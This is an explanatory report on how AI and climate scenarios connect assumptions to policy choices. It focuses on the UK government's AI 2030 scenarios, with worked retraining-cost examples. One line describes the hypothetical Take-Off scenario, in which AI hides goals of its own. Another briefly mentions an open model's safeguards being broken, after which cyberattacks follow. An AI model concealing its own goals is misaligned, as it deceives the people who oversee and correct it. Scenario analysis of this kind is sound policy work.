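# How AI scenarios link assumptions to policy

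## What it means to link an assumption to a policy

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, built from stated assumptions. AI scenarios start from assumptions about, for example, how fast AI improves, how much companies invest in it, or how many firms control it. Governments, companies and research institutes write them to help decide what to do now, such as whether to license the most capable systems or how much money to set aside for workers who lose their jobs. To help with such decisions, a scenario needs links, which are stated reasons why a given effect, policy or outcome follows if an assumption holds.

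Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, for the American research organisation RAND. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they write that decision-makers have historically made too little use of forecasts, partly because the forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. Their example is a forecast that gives some event a 20 percent chance. A minister who reads it still does not know whether a new law would lower the chance to 10 percent or leave it unchanged. In an earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts which research questions mattered most. How to make forecasts "action-guiding" was among the top priorities, though only 12 people did the final scoring.

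### Scenarios that predict, explore or start from a goal

Modern scenario writing began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND. The oil company Shell took it up around 1970. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) retells the best-known success story, in which Shell coped better with the 1980s fall in oil prices because its managers had already thought through scenarios that included one. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell.

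People have never agreed on what counts as a scenario. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered. A predictive scenario answers "What will happen?", an explorative one answers "What can happen?", and a normative one answers how to reach a target. The paper notes that Kahn would not have called anything predictive a scenario. The 2022 glossary of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, also states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. It describes a scenario as a plausible account of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about "key driving forces" and relationships.

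Policy enters predictive, explorative and normative scenarios at different points. Someone writing a predictive scenario has to guess which policies governments will adopt and include them in the scenario. An explorative scenario may cover only what lies outside the decision-maker's control, so that an analyst can add a policy afterwards and compare the results. Climate researchers often start from a baseline without new policies for this purpose. An explorative scenario may also follow what happens if the decision-maker acts in a certain way. A normative scenario starts with a goal, such as zero net greenhouse gas emissions from a country's land by 2060, and works backwards to the policies that would achieve it. A reader who takes it for a predictive scenario will mistake those recommended policies for a forecast.

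### The chain from driver to outcome

Most attempts to connect AI with policy fit a chain of five steps. The same chain works in climate research or water planning, with warming or river flow in place of AI capability. The example in the right-hand column below is invented, including its numbers.

| Step | What belongs there | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A factor that people assume will shape the future, such as computing power, investment or international rivalry | Companies keep raising their spending on computing |
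| AI capability | What AI systems can do | AI can do 20 percent of all paid tasks |
| Effect on society | What changes once people use that capability | 400,000 workers lose their jobs |
| Policy choice | What a government or company does about it | A year of income support, at 15,000 euros per displaced worker |
| Outcome | What happens under that policy | The scheme costs 6 billion euros, out of a budget of 8 billion |

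The country has 10 million workers. To get from the capability to the lost jobs, two more assumptions are necessary. Suppose that firms actually hand over half of the tasks that AI can do, which makes 10 percent of all tasks, and that 40 percent of this automated work turns into lost jobs, while the rest leads to more output or to different work for the same people. Then:

10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 400,000 displaced workers

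400,000 × 15,000 euros = 6 billion euros

If the 40 percent becomes 80 percent and everything else, including the technology and the policy, stays the same, the number of displaced workers doubles to 800,000. The scheme then costs 12 billion euros, which is 4 billion more than the government has. Changing one assumption about how employers behave is enough to make the scheme unaffordable.

The policy can also change the effect it responds to. In the example, every displaced worker draws support for exactly one year, but the payments may allow people to look longer for a good job. If the average search lasts fifteen months and payments continue throughout, the cost rises from 6 billion to 7.5 billion. An analyst who assumes the policy doesn't affect the number of people out of work will miss this increase.

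Real scenarios are weakest at about the same place, where they move from what AI can do to how it affects society. Sarma and colleagues divide this process into three stages. A capability first exists, then companies put it into widely used products or workflows, and finally it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Past technologies are a poor guide to the length of the gaps between stages. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. According to Sarma and colleagues, no model with validated parameters yet links technical capability to social transformation. The 50 percent and the 40 percent in the invented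 example stand in for this missing knowledge, so a critic should question them first.

A policy can take effect before the whole chain unfolds. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments respond to dangerous capabilities as soon as they exist, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Retraining and unemployment support can wait until job losses are observed, if the government has already built the means to deliver them. A policy pathway is a planned sequence of such actions over time, with the conditions under which each begins or is replaced by another. A trigger is a condition that planners set beforehand, such as a certain rate of job loss.

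Lempert and colleagues use a similar scheme, which they call XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, L for the policy levers, M for the measures by which people judge the result, and R for the relationships that connect them. In terms of the chain, drivers are X, policy choices are L, outcomes are M, and links are R. In this scheme, X and R together make up a future state of the world, so two scenarios can share every driver and still differ in their assumptions about how one step leads to the next.

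### Equations, decision rules and stories

A link can be an equation, a decision rule or a step in a story, and a critic would check something different in each.

The multiplication above is a link written as an equation. A critic can change a number and recalculate, and can also see what the equation leaves out. Economists criticised World3 in this way. World3 was the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that warned of a collapse of the world economy. Lempert and colleagues review the objections. World3 had no prices, so a scarce resource did not become more expensive and give people a reason to use less of it or find a substitute. It gave fixed shares of capital to farming, industry and resource extraction, whereas real markets would have moved capital between them. Critics also thought its assumptions about technical progress were so pessimistic that a modeller using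 it in 1900 would have predicted catastrophe for the twentieth century. They could make such specific objections because the modellers had written down their assumptions. But a critic can find a doubtful equation without knowing the correct one. Lempert and colleagues point out that no test can settle the right structure for a model of the distant future, because the data needed to decide it do not exist yet.

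A decision rule has the form "if this happens, do that". Sarma and colleagues suggest, for instance, that planners revise any scenario of slow progress if AI systems come to automate more than 50 percent of AI research. A critic can ask whether anyone can measure that share, whether 50 percent is early enough to leave time to act, and whether anybody will follow the rule. Measurement is difficult because much of the evidence is self-reported by researchers at the leading laboratories, and the laboratories own the best data. Sarma and colleagues themselves have doubts about whether the rule would be followed. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and no single one of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy. They would rather use such indicators to structure regular reassessment than commit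 governments in advance to a particular response. A decision rule also doesn't establish whether the action will work, which needs a separate link.

In a story, the link is usually somebody's motive. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked 119 people in the European Union, including news readers, content creators and technology developers, to write scenarios of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news in five years' time. Each scenario needed a setting, characters with motivations and goals, and a plot in which their actions and other events lead to some impact. A critic can ask whether a person with that motive would really act that way, whether someone else would step in, and whether the events could happen in that order. But the critic has no number to change and no way to learn how often things would turn out like this. Kieslich and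 colleagues told the writers that good scenarios are creative, specific, believable and plausible, but a story can be all of these and still be very unlikely. People can, however, write stories about effects that nobody has an equation for, and in a new field most effects are of this kind.

### Deep uncertainty

Sometimes experts cannot agree on the links. Lempert and colleagues use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model connects the driving forces, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes.

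AI fits the description well. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30 percent. That question was about a capability and has a fairly clear yes-or-no answer, unlike questions about jobs or the balance of power between states.

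Decision analysts usually give each possible future a probability, work out the average result of each policy and choose the policy with the best average. This goes wrong under deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues expect the parties to a dispute to choose whatever probabilities favour the policy they already wanted. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on predictions can, in such conditions, undermine trust as well as hinder good decisions. In the invented country, if one camp of economists were sure of the 6 billion and the other of the 12 billion, an official who budgeted for 9 billion would be using a figure that neither camp believed.

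Lempert and colleagues propose instead to run each policy through many scenarios, from hundreds to millions, and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them compared with the other options. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given future. Policies chosen this way often adapt as new information comes in. For example, the invented government could begin with 6 billion and pass a law now that releases more money if claims rise above a set level. A serious objection to doing without probabilities, which climate researchers have argued over for years, is that if the experts decline to say how likely each future is, everyone else will make their own estimates, and those will probably be worse.

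### Why a conditional forecast does not measure a policy's effect

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to make their forecasts more useful by answering conditional questions, such as how the expected path of AI would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. A conditional forecast estimates how likely an outcome is if some other event happens. It can badly mislead policymakers who treat it as the link between a policy and its outcome, because governments do not adopt policies at random and often act when the danger is already high.

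A second invented example has 200 equally likely futures, 100 in which AI is highly dangerous and 100 in which it is not. Governments pass a strict safety law in 80 of the dangerous futures but in only 20 of the safer ones. The law cuts the chance of a major accident from 50 percent to 30 percent in the dangerous futures, and from 10 percent to 5 percent in the safer ones.

| | Futures with the law | Accidents | Futures without the law | Accidents |
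|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 80 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Low danger | 20 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 100 | 18 |

A forecaster who knows all this will correctly put the chance of an accident at 25 percent if the law passes and 18 percent if it does not. A legislator who compares the two numbers will wrongly conclude that the law causes accidents. If governments passed the law in all 200 futures, there would be 35 accidents, or 17.5 percent, and if they never passed it, there would be 60, or 30 percent. The law lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points, even though the forecaster's estimate is 7 points higher if it passes.

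Neither forecast is mistaken. News that the law has passed is evidence that the world is one of the dangerous ones, and a good forecaster takes it into account. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasts influence funding and regulators' sense of urgency, so a gloomy forecast may also be one reason the law passes.

To estimate the law's effect, a forecaster can hold the danger constant and compare 30 percent with 50, or 5 percent with 10. The forecaster can also ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the law passed, since a coin toss carries no information about the danger. Both questions are harder to score than an ordinary forecast, because the law will either pass or not, and nobody will observe the same world with and without it.

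## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

A planner can avoid the legislator's mistake by specifying the danger first and adding the law afterwards. The UK's Government Office for Science has written two sets of AI scenarios for this kind of use. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as quick work for an international AI safety summit in November 2023. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026 and is intended as a common baseline for every government department.

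### From 32 combinations to five

In 2023 the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. With their help it listed 27 factors that looked important and highly uncertain, such as whether developers would be able to explain what goes on inside their models. It grouped these into five broad uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, it described two extreme outcomes for 2030. The extremes for capability were AI that still only answered requests under human supervision and an early form of AGI that set its own goals and improved itself. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 possible combinations.

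The team cut this list with morphological analysis, a method for combining several factors without an equation that connects them. The analyst writes down the possible states of each factor, compares them two at a time, and removes every combination containing two states that cannot plausibly occur together. Five factors with two states each make 40 pairs to judge, and each rejected pair removes eight of the 32 worlds. The experts evidently accepted that very capable AI could go with low use, because one of the final scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, scored 5 out of 5 for capability and 2 for use.

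Thirteen scenarios passed the consistency check. Experts then voted for the five they found sufficiently diverse and interesting. Because these criteria do not measure probability, one of the eight rejected scenarios may well be more likely than one of the five chosen.

The pairwise judgements can be just as debatable. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same method for its own AI scenarios and has published some of the combinations it left out. It started with nine yes-or-no factors, which make 512 combinations, so each rejected pair removed 128 of them. It ruled out an escalating race between the US and China in a world where AI does not greatly speed up AI research, because it judged that governments would not then treat AI as a national security priority. A critic could answer that governments have raced before to build weapons that did not improve themselves.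 The Centre also left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It concedes that such a world is not unlikely, but it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. Readers who didn't know this might think the missing scenario was impossible.

For the 2026 update, the Government Office for Science separated job losses from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without putting the same share of people out of work. There were now six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, but the office describes no new round of elimination and voting. It rewrote the old scenarios, merged two of them, added a new one and put the result through expert workshops and peer review. Some changes made a scenario's assumptions consistent with each other. For example, the 2023 scenario about mass job losses scored only 3 for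 adoption, and the office gave its successor a 5 because job losses on that scale would require widespread adoption.

### The five futures

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030. A 1 for capability still means AI that is substantially better than in mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. A high score is desirable for security but undesirable for job losses, so adding up a row would be meaningless.

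| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress slows after 2028. Many firms use AI but give it little autonomy, and it adds little to growth. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Progress slows, and freely downloadable models come close to the best. Businesses benefit, and so do cybercriminals. |
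| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved. The economy booms and unemployment is stable. |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI is equally capable, but firms replace staff with it. Two US companies dominate and profits flow abroad. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides goals of its own. Growth is fast, and so is the arms race. |

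The table uses the scores in the scenario texts, which give Slow Burn a 3 for access. An annex gives it a 2, so anyone entering the scores in a spreadsheet has to choose between the two.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair for studying the links between assumptions and policy. They describe AI capability in almost the same words, yet one has stable unemployment and the other has recession-level unemployment. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more, new kinds of work appear, and law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and the unemployed then spend less, which cancels almost all of the growth that advanced AI would have brought. The office has in effect given two answers to how capability turns into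 social change, a question for which Sarma and colleagues found no validated model. Both answers are verbal, and neither scenario includes an unemployment rate or a number of displaced workers.

The office also lists how each uncertainty tends to move with the others. One link that is easy to overlook is that better security may lead to more job losses, because employers give secure AI systems more autonomy and less supervision. A minister who funds AI safety research would want to know this, though it is only a tendency, since the Augmented Growth scenario combines the highest security score with few job losses.

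### Leaving the government out

The scenarios are supposed to exclude any new action by the UK government. If one already included a tax on automation, nobody could use it to find out what such a tax would achieve. In 2023 the Government Office for Science called it implausible that the government would actually do nothing. But the rule made the first set of scenarios more pessimistic. Most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require policy, so the office deliberately included no largely benign future. Members of the public who were shown the scenarios put safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, perhaps partly because of what they had read. The office corrected for the missing benign future in 2026 with a scenario called Augmented Growth.

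The scenarios also assume some British policy. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the "Five Eyes" nations have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the US and the UK, so the British government has apparently agreed to these standards. AI has also transformed public services, much of which the state runs. An official who used this scenario to test whether the UK should join international safety standards would find that it already assumes the benefit of joining. Foreign governments make policy freely in all five scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies decides who gets the best AI, and China has nationalised its AI industry.

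The Government Office for Science covers the first three steps of the chain: drivers, capability and effects on society. It gives no likelihoods. Users have to supply the policy, the reason it should work, a measure of success and an estimate of the outcome. For these remaining steps, the office mostly offers questions about which features of each future would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what officials would have to start, stop or change today. *Policy Stress-testing*, a government worksheet for people who run such workshops, has participants hear the scenarios, introduce or invent policy options, test them against every scenario and then discuss the findings.

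The office recommends two further exercises. One is backcasting, which starts from a desired future, as a normative scenario does. The other examines shocks, such as the discovery that safety checks on AI models don't work because nobody can test a general system in all its applications.

### A retraining guarantee in five futures

Suppose, as an invented example, that the government promised a year of free retraining, with a living allowance, to anyone who loses a job to AI. It would count the scheme as a success if most participants were back in work within a year of finishing, at close to their old pay. The middle column of the table below summarises the government's scenarios, and the right-hand column contains inferences that are not in them.

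| Scenario | What the Government Office for Science describes | Inference about the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Mostly junior, routine jobs disappear, or firms just hire fewer people. Displaced workers often accept much lower pay. | Affordable. It may get people back to work and still miss its target for pay. |
| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some managers. Most find other work, often at much lower pay. | Demand comes in waves from a few sectors. Many participants would have found a job anyway, so the main possible gain is better pay. |
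| Augmented Growth | Many new jobs appear in the AI industry and in overseeing AI. Real wages grow quickly in exposed jobs. | The scheme does best here, but employers might have paid for much of the training themselves. |
| Transformation Economy | Only half of those replaced find new work. The new jobs need manual skill, physical presence or human contact. Tax revenue from wages falls. | Office workers would have to retrain for care or construction. Claims peak just when the government is short of money. |
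| Take-Off | Again only half find new work. The economy grows fast, but asset owners receive most of the gains. Robots can do complex work in many industries. | The country can afford the scheme if the government taxes capital. A skill may lose its value before the course ends. |

The figure of one half is one of the few numbers in the scenarios, and users have to add others to work out whether the guarantee would raise employment. In Transformation Economy, 50 out of 100 displaced workers find a job without help. If the other 50 retrain at £20,000 each, the scheme costs £1 million. If employers have 20 vacancies they cannot fill for lack of trained applicants, the scheme can put 20 more people into work, at a cost of £50,000 per job. If there are no such vacancies, the newly trained can only take jobs that somebody else would have got, and the guarantee adds nothing to employment. The result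 therefore depends on the number of such vacancies, which the scenario doesn't give. The office mentions labour shortages in this scenario, but they come from experienced professionals leaving, and people with a year's training cannot replace them.

The exercise is more helpful for finding design faults. In Slow Burn, some firms respond to AI by not hiring, and in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, entry-level recruitment has collapsed in many sectors. A young person who never got a first job would have no claim, because they have not lost one. The government can fix this fault, which appears in three of the five scenarios, by changing the eligibility rule now. The value of the courses also depends on the scenario. Training in how to integrate and audit AI leads to many jobs in Augmented Growth but few in Slow Burn or Open Frontier, and in Transformation Economy and Take-Off the openings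 are largely in physical and personal work, so it would be a mistake to sign ten-year contracts for any one kind of course.

In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the government would also need a way out of the policy. It could decide in advance that if fewer than half of the graduates find work within six months, new money will go to income support instead of more courses. Both figures are again invented, and officials would have to check whether they can collect the data in time.

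A table of this kind does not show that a policy can affect which scenario occurs. If employers know that the state will support the people they dismiss, they may automate sooner, which would move the country from Augmented Growth towards Transformation Economy. The office asks users to consider whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely.

### Capable AI that few people use

The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, since reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. It admits this may not hold if access is heavily restricted or if organisations, laws and customs stand in the way, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. None of its five scenarios combines capable AI with low adoption. Adoption is at least 4 in every scenario where capability is 3 or higher. The 2023 set included one with that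 combination, Unpredictable Advanced AI, but the office merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is 4.

The office's own evidence suggests the omission matters. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees did. In one experiment the office cites, 90 percent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice scored higher for quality. Research by Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, suggests people use AI for only a fraction of the work it could already do.

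The missing world, with capability at 5 and adoption at 2, might be the most awkward one for the retraining guarantee. Few people would claim at first, and a finance ministry looking for savings might close the scheme. A court ruling or a fall in prices could then remove the obstacle to adoption, and firms would adopt systems that had been good enough for years. Job losses would come later than in Take-Off, and perhaps more suddenly.

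The office lists the other conditions for the scenarios with high adoption and many job losses. Using AI for a job must become much cheaper than employing a person, and the UK must keep its access to foreign models. Staff must change how they work, and regulation, large redistribution of income or public backlash must not get in the way. These conditions are good candidates for monitoring because officials can observe most of them well before unemployment rises.

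### The lowest score and the Riemann hypothesis

A set of scenarios also needs a believable lower limit. At the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" and struggles to produce new insights. The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios both assume this level of capability.

Five months after the office published it, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, released on 20 November 2026, was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had accepted the proof, and two tools had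 confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis.

Whether this contradicts the lowest score depends on the word "autonomously". Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, reported on the day that Alpöge wrote he had found the proof "working with Claude". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The office's description allows for a breakthrough made by a person and an AI system together, as this one was.

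It leaves much less room for a smaller result from August. Anthropic had asked an internal research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model did not prove it, but it raised a known lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) covers part of this work. One copy of Claude wrote a brief for another without human help. The second copy worked for three and a half hours, found that the suggested approach did not work, and reached its result by a different one. People had chosen the overall problem and two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work afterwards, but the model came up with the new idea.

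In mathematics, then, AI had passed the office's lowest capability score for 2030 by the summer of 2026. The office lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts only from a score of 3 upwards. Its examples for a score of 1 are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. AI may not yet have passed the lowest score in other fields. Mathematics is unusually good training material because a computer can check a proof, and the office warns that gains there may not carry over to work such as designing experiments. The lowest score also describes AI that does not keep learning once in use and has trouble with long, open-ended tasks, and proofs don't test whether AI has overcome these limitations.

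A sensible user would keep Slow Burn, correct the part about mathematics, and ask whether the correction matters for the policy being considered. It hardly matters for the retraining guarantee, since very few people prove theorems for a living. It matters more for a research council deciding how many mathematicians to train.

### How the health department used them

According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the scenarios to stress-test their policies. In the one case it describes, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it saw the open question as how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from such AI. The department then chose three of the five scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future and examined how each would affect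 the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. It used interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the results were credible and what they had missed.

This procedure is more thorough than an afternoon workshop, and the department reinterpreted the uncertainties intelligently. For instance, it turned global cooperation partly into a question of whether Britain builds or buys its AI. But it dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which public attitudes deter the use of AI in healthcare. A hospital plan that relies on AI to save staff time would do worst in those scenarios, and the department's test could not have revealed this. The office also doesn't report which strategies the department tested or whether it changed any of them, so the case is weak evidence that scenarios improve policy.

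### Two other designs

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives governments a role in its five scenarios, written for the Centre for Future Generations. Each scenario has baseline assumptions, a year-by-year account and two endings. The Plateau, for example, assumes that developers run out of good training data, AI agents fail at long tasks, firms adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. In 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run. In the first ending the run disappoints, and the world gets cheap, useful AI with fewer grand promises. In the second the run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards by December 2027, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The US, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models in 2028, but by then nobody can remove the copies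 already on the internet.

The story includes a good reason why such a ban might come too late. It doesn't show what an earlier ban would have achieved, because the two endings differ in whether the training run works, not in what governments decide. To work that out, the reader would have to write a third ending, with the same successful run and a ban in early 2027, and decide whether other countries would have joined the ban.

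Policy is also among the nine factors behind the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. One factor is a binding agreement by at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to restrict the most powerful models. The Centre defines all nine about this precisely, so people can later check which came true, whereas a score of 3 in the UK scenarios has no such definition. However, the UK design leaves more room for jobs to vary. The Centre treated fast adoption and job losses as consequences of other factors, mainly AI's capabilities, and removed both from its list, so its combinations never vary them separately. The Centre also cites the UK scenarios to support its choice of method, so the resemblance between the two sets is weak evidence for either.

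The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the scenarios as material for stress tests, much as the British office does. The Centre advises Europe in a separate set of recommendations, with six urgent actions meant to matter across different AI futures. They include a unified framework for EU capital markets and salaries close to industry levels for AI experts in government.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) covers a narrower subject, but it goes all the way from assumptions to recommendations. Gahntz, a senior fellow at the technology organisation Mozilla, asks how interchangeable AI models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Two answers to each question give four futures, and Gahntz keeps all four, so critics can't object that one was wrongly ruled out. In Generic AI, models are cheap and interchangeable, like medicines after their patents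 expire. In Brent Crude AI, they are interchangeable, but only giant companies can afford to make them. In Big AI, models are costly and differ in quality, and in Specialized Frontiers, they are affordable and excel in particular industries.

Gahntz then works out who makes the money in each future. Application developers do well where models are cheap and interchangeable. Providers of chips and computing power do well in all four futures, so Gahntz recommends that Europe make it easier to switch between cloud companies, whichever future arrives. Public procurement, interoperability rules and conditions on public AI spending also help in all or most of the four. Gahntz says openly that the goal is an AI market that a handful of companies do not control. A government that mainly wanted cheap AI as soon as possible could accept the same four futures and choose different policies.

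A policy that works in all four scenarios has been tested against only two uncertainties. Neither concerns whether the US will keep selling its best AI abroad, which the Government Office for Science treats as an open question for the 2030s. If the US restricted access, a European company's right to move from one American cloud provider to another would be of little use.

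## How climate research adds policy to its scenarios

The British scenarios leave out new policy so that officials can add it themselves. Climate researchers have worked this way for longer, and they quantify their scenarios. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five accounts of how the world might develop until 2100 if governments adopt no new climate policy. Because many researchers start from the same five pathways, readers can compare their studies of climate policy.

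### Five worlds without new climate policy

*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) reports that large teams of experts wrote the stories first. The experts rated the world in each story by how hard it would be to cut emissions there and how hard it would be to adapt to warming.

| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Adapting | The world in brief |
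|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Easier | Easier | Countries cooperate, inequality falls and people use less energy and material. |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Medium | Medium | Past trends continue, with uneven progress. |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Hard | Hard | Nationalism returns, trade suffers, and education and technology stagnate. |
| SSP4, Inequality | Easier | Hard | A well-educated elite has clean technology while many others stay poor. |
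| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled Development | Hard | Easier | Coal, oil and gas power rapid growth, and people become rich enough to protect themselves. |

Other groups then turned the stories into figures for each country. The population model starts from assumptions about births, deaths, migration and schooling. Women's schooling strongly affects how many children they have. SSP3, with poor schooling, reaches 12.6 billion people in 2100, while SSP1 and SSP5 have about 7 billion. By then 60 percent of people live in cities in SSP3 and 92 percent in SSP1, SSP4 and SSP5. Average yearly income is about 20,000 dollars in SSP3 and almost 140,000 in SSP5, at 2005 prices.

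In *Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Xexakis, Spatharidou and Bala (2026) found that the scenarios' numerical indicators diverged from what their stories imply about democracy.

Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and land use, do the next step. A model takes population and economic output from the pathway, works out how much energy and food people will want, and calculates how the world will supply them, given assumptions about fuel reserves and the cost of each technology. The emissions follow from this:

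CO2 emissions = economic output × energy used per dollar × CO2 per unit of energy

In SSP5, 7 billion people with 140,000 dollars each produce 980 trillion dollars a year. The model puts emissions at more than 120 billion tonnes of CO2, or a little over 120 grams per dollar. A climate policy added to this scenario has to work mainly by reducing emissions per dollar, because few governments would deliberately make their citizens poorer.

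Six teams ran such models, though not every team covered every pathway. For each pathway they chose one run as the "marker", the version they recommend to other researchers. Riahi and colleagues warn that a marker is not a central estimate. A simple climate model then converted the emissions into radiative forcing, the extra energy that human influences add to the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. Without new climate policy, forcing in 2100 is about 5 in SSP1, 6.5 in SSP2 and 7.2 in SSP3, and only SSP5 reaches 8.5.

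These baselines include no new climate policy, but they do include other policies. In *SSP3*, Fujimori, Hasegawa and colleagues (2016) found that CO2 emissions are higher in SSP3 than in SSP2, but forcing ends up similar. This is mainly because governments in SSP3 do little about air pollution, and some of the particles in dirty air cool the planet. *Recognizing distinctiveness of SSP3-7.0 for use in impact assessments* warns that researchers studying the effects of warming may not know this when they choose an SSP3 scenario as their high-end case. They could mistake the effects of weak air pollution policy for effects of greenhouse gases.

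The baselines also leave out the damage from warming. The 140,000 dollars that people earn in SSP5 doesn't account for any losses from that scenario's extreme warming. Modellers omit the damage so that researchers who calculate it later don't count it twice. In *Climate Impacts in Scenarios*, Tebaldi (2026) argues that impact research has advanced enough for modellers to start including it.

### Policy as a separate layer

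Researchers turn a baseline into a policy scenario by adding a climate target and assumptions about how governments pursue it. The strictest target in the 2017 exercise was a forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre in 2100, which roughly corresponds to 2 degrees of warming. In *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, Kriegler and colleagues (2014) proposed that researchers also agree on a few standard sets of assumptions about how governments pursue the target, which they called shared climate policy assumptions. These form a third dimension, alongside the pathway and the climate target. Riahi and colleagues used the following versions, all of which assume only moderate and fragmented action before 2020.

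| Pathway | When countries join a global effort | How well policy covers emissions from land use |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | From 2020 | Effectively |
| SSP2 | Between 2020 and 2040 | Partly: farming well, deforestation less so |
| SSP3 | Richer regions between 2020 and 2040, poorer ones between 2030 and 2050 | Hardly at all |
| SSP4 | From 2020 | Partly, as in SSP2 |
| SSP5 | Between 2020 and 2040 | Effectively |

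Researchers then use each model to try to find a way to meet the target under these conditions, and the carbon price required measures how difficult that is. For the 2.6 target, the average price was about 9 dollars per tonne of CO2 in the SSP1 marker and 25 dollars in the SSP5 marker. Both figures look low because Riahi and colleagues discounted future prices by 5 percent a year. At that rate, a price of 100 dollars in 2050 counts as 14 dollars in 2010. The price depended even more on the model than on the pathway. In SSP2 alone, estimates for the same target ranged from 10 to 110 dollars across models.

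The gap between the 9 and the 25 dollars only partly supports the conclusion that an SSP1 society makes climate policy cheaper, because the policy assumptions differ as well. Riahi and colleagues chose those assumptions mainly to reinforce the difficulty that each story already described, so SSP1 got early cooperation and SSP5 got some delay. The models also leave out climate damage, so a finance minister can see what the policy costs but not what it saves.

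### A target that no model could reach

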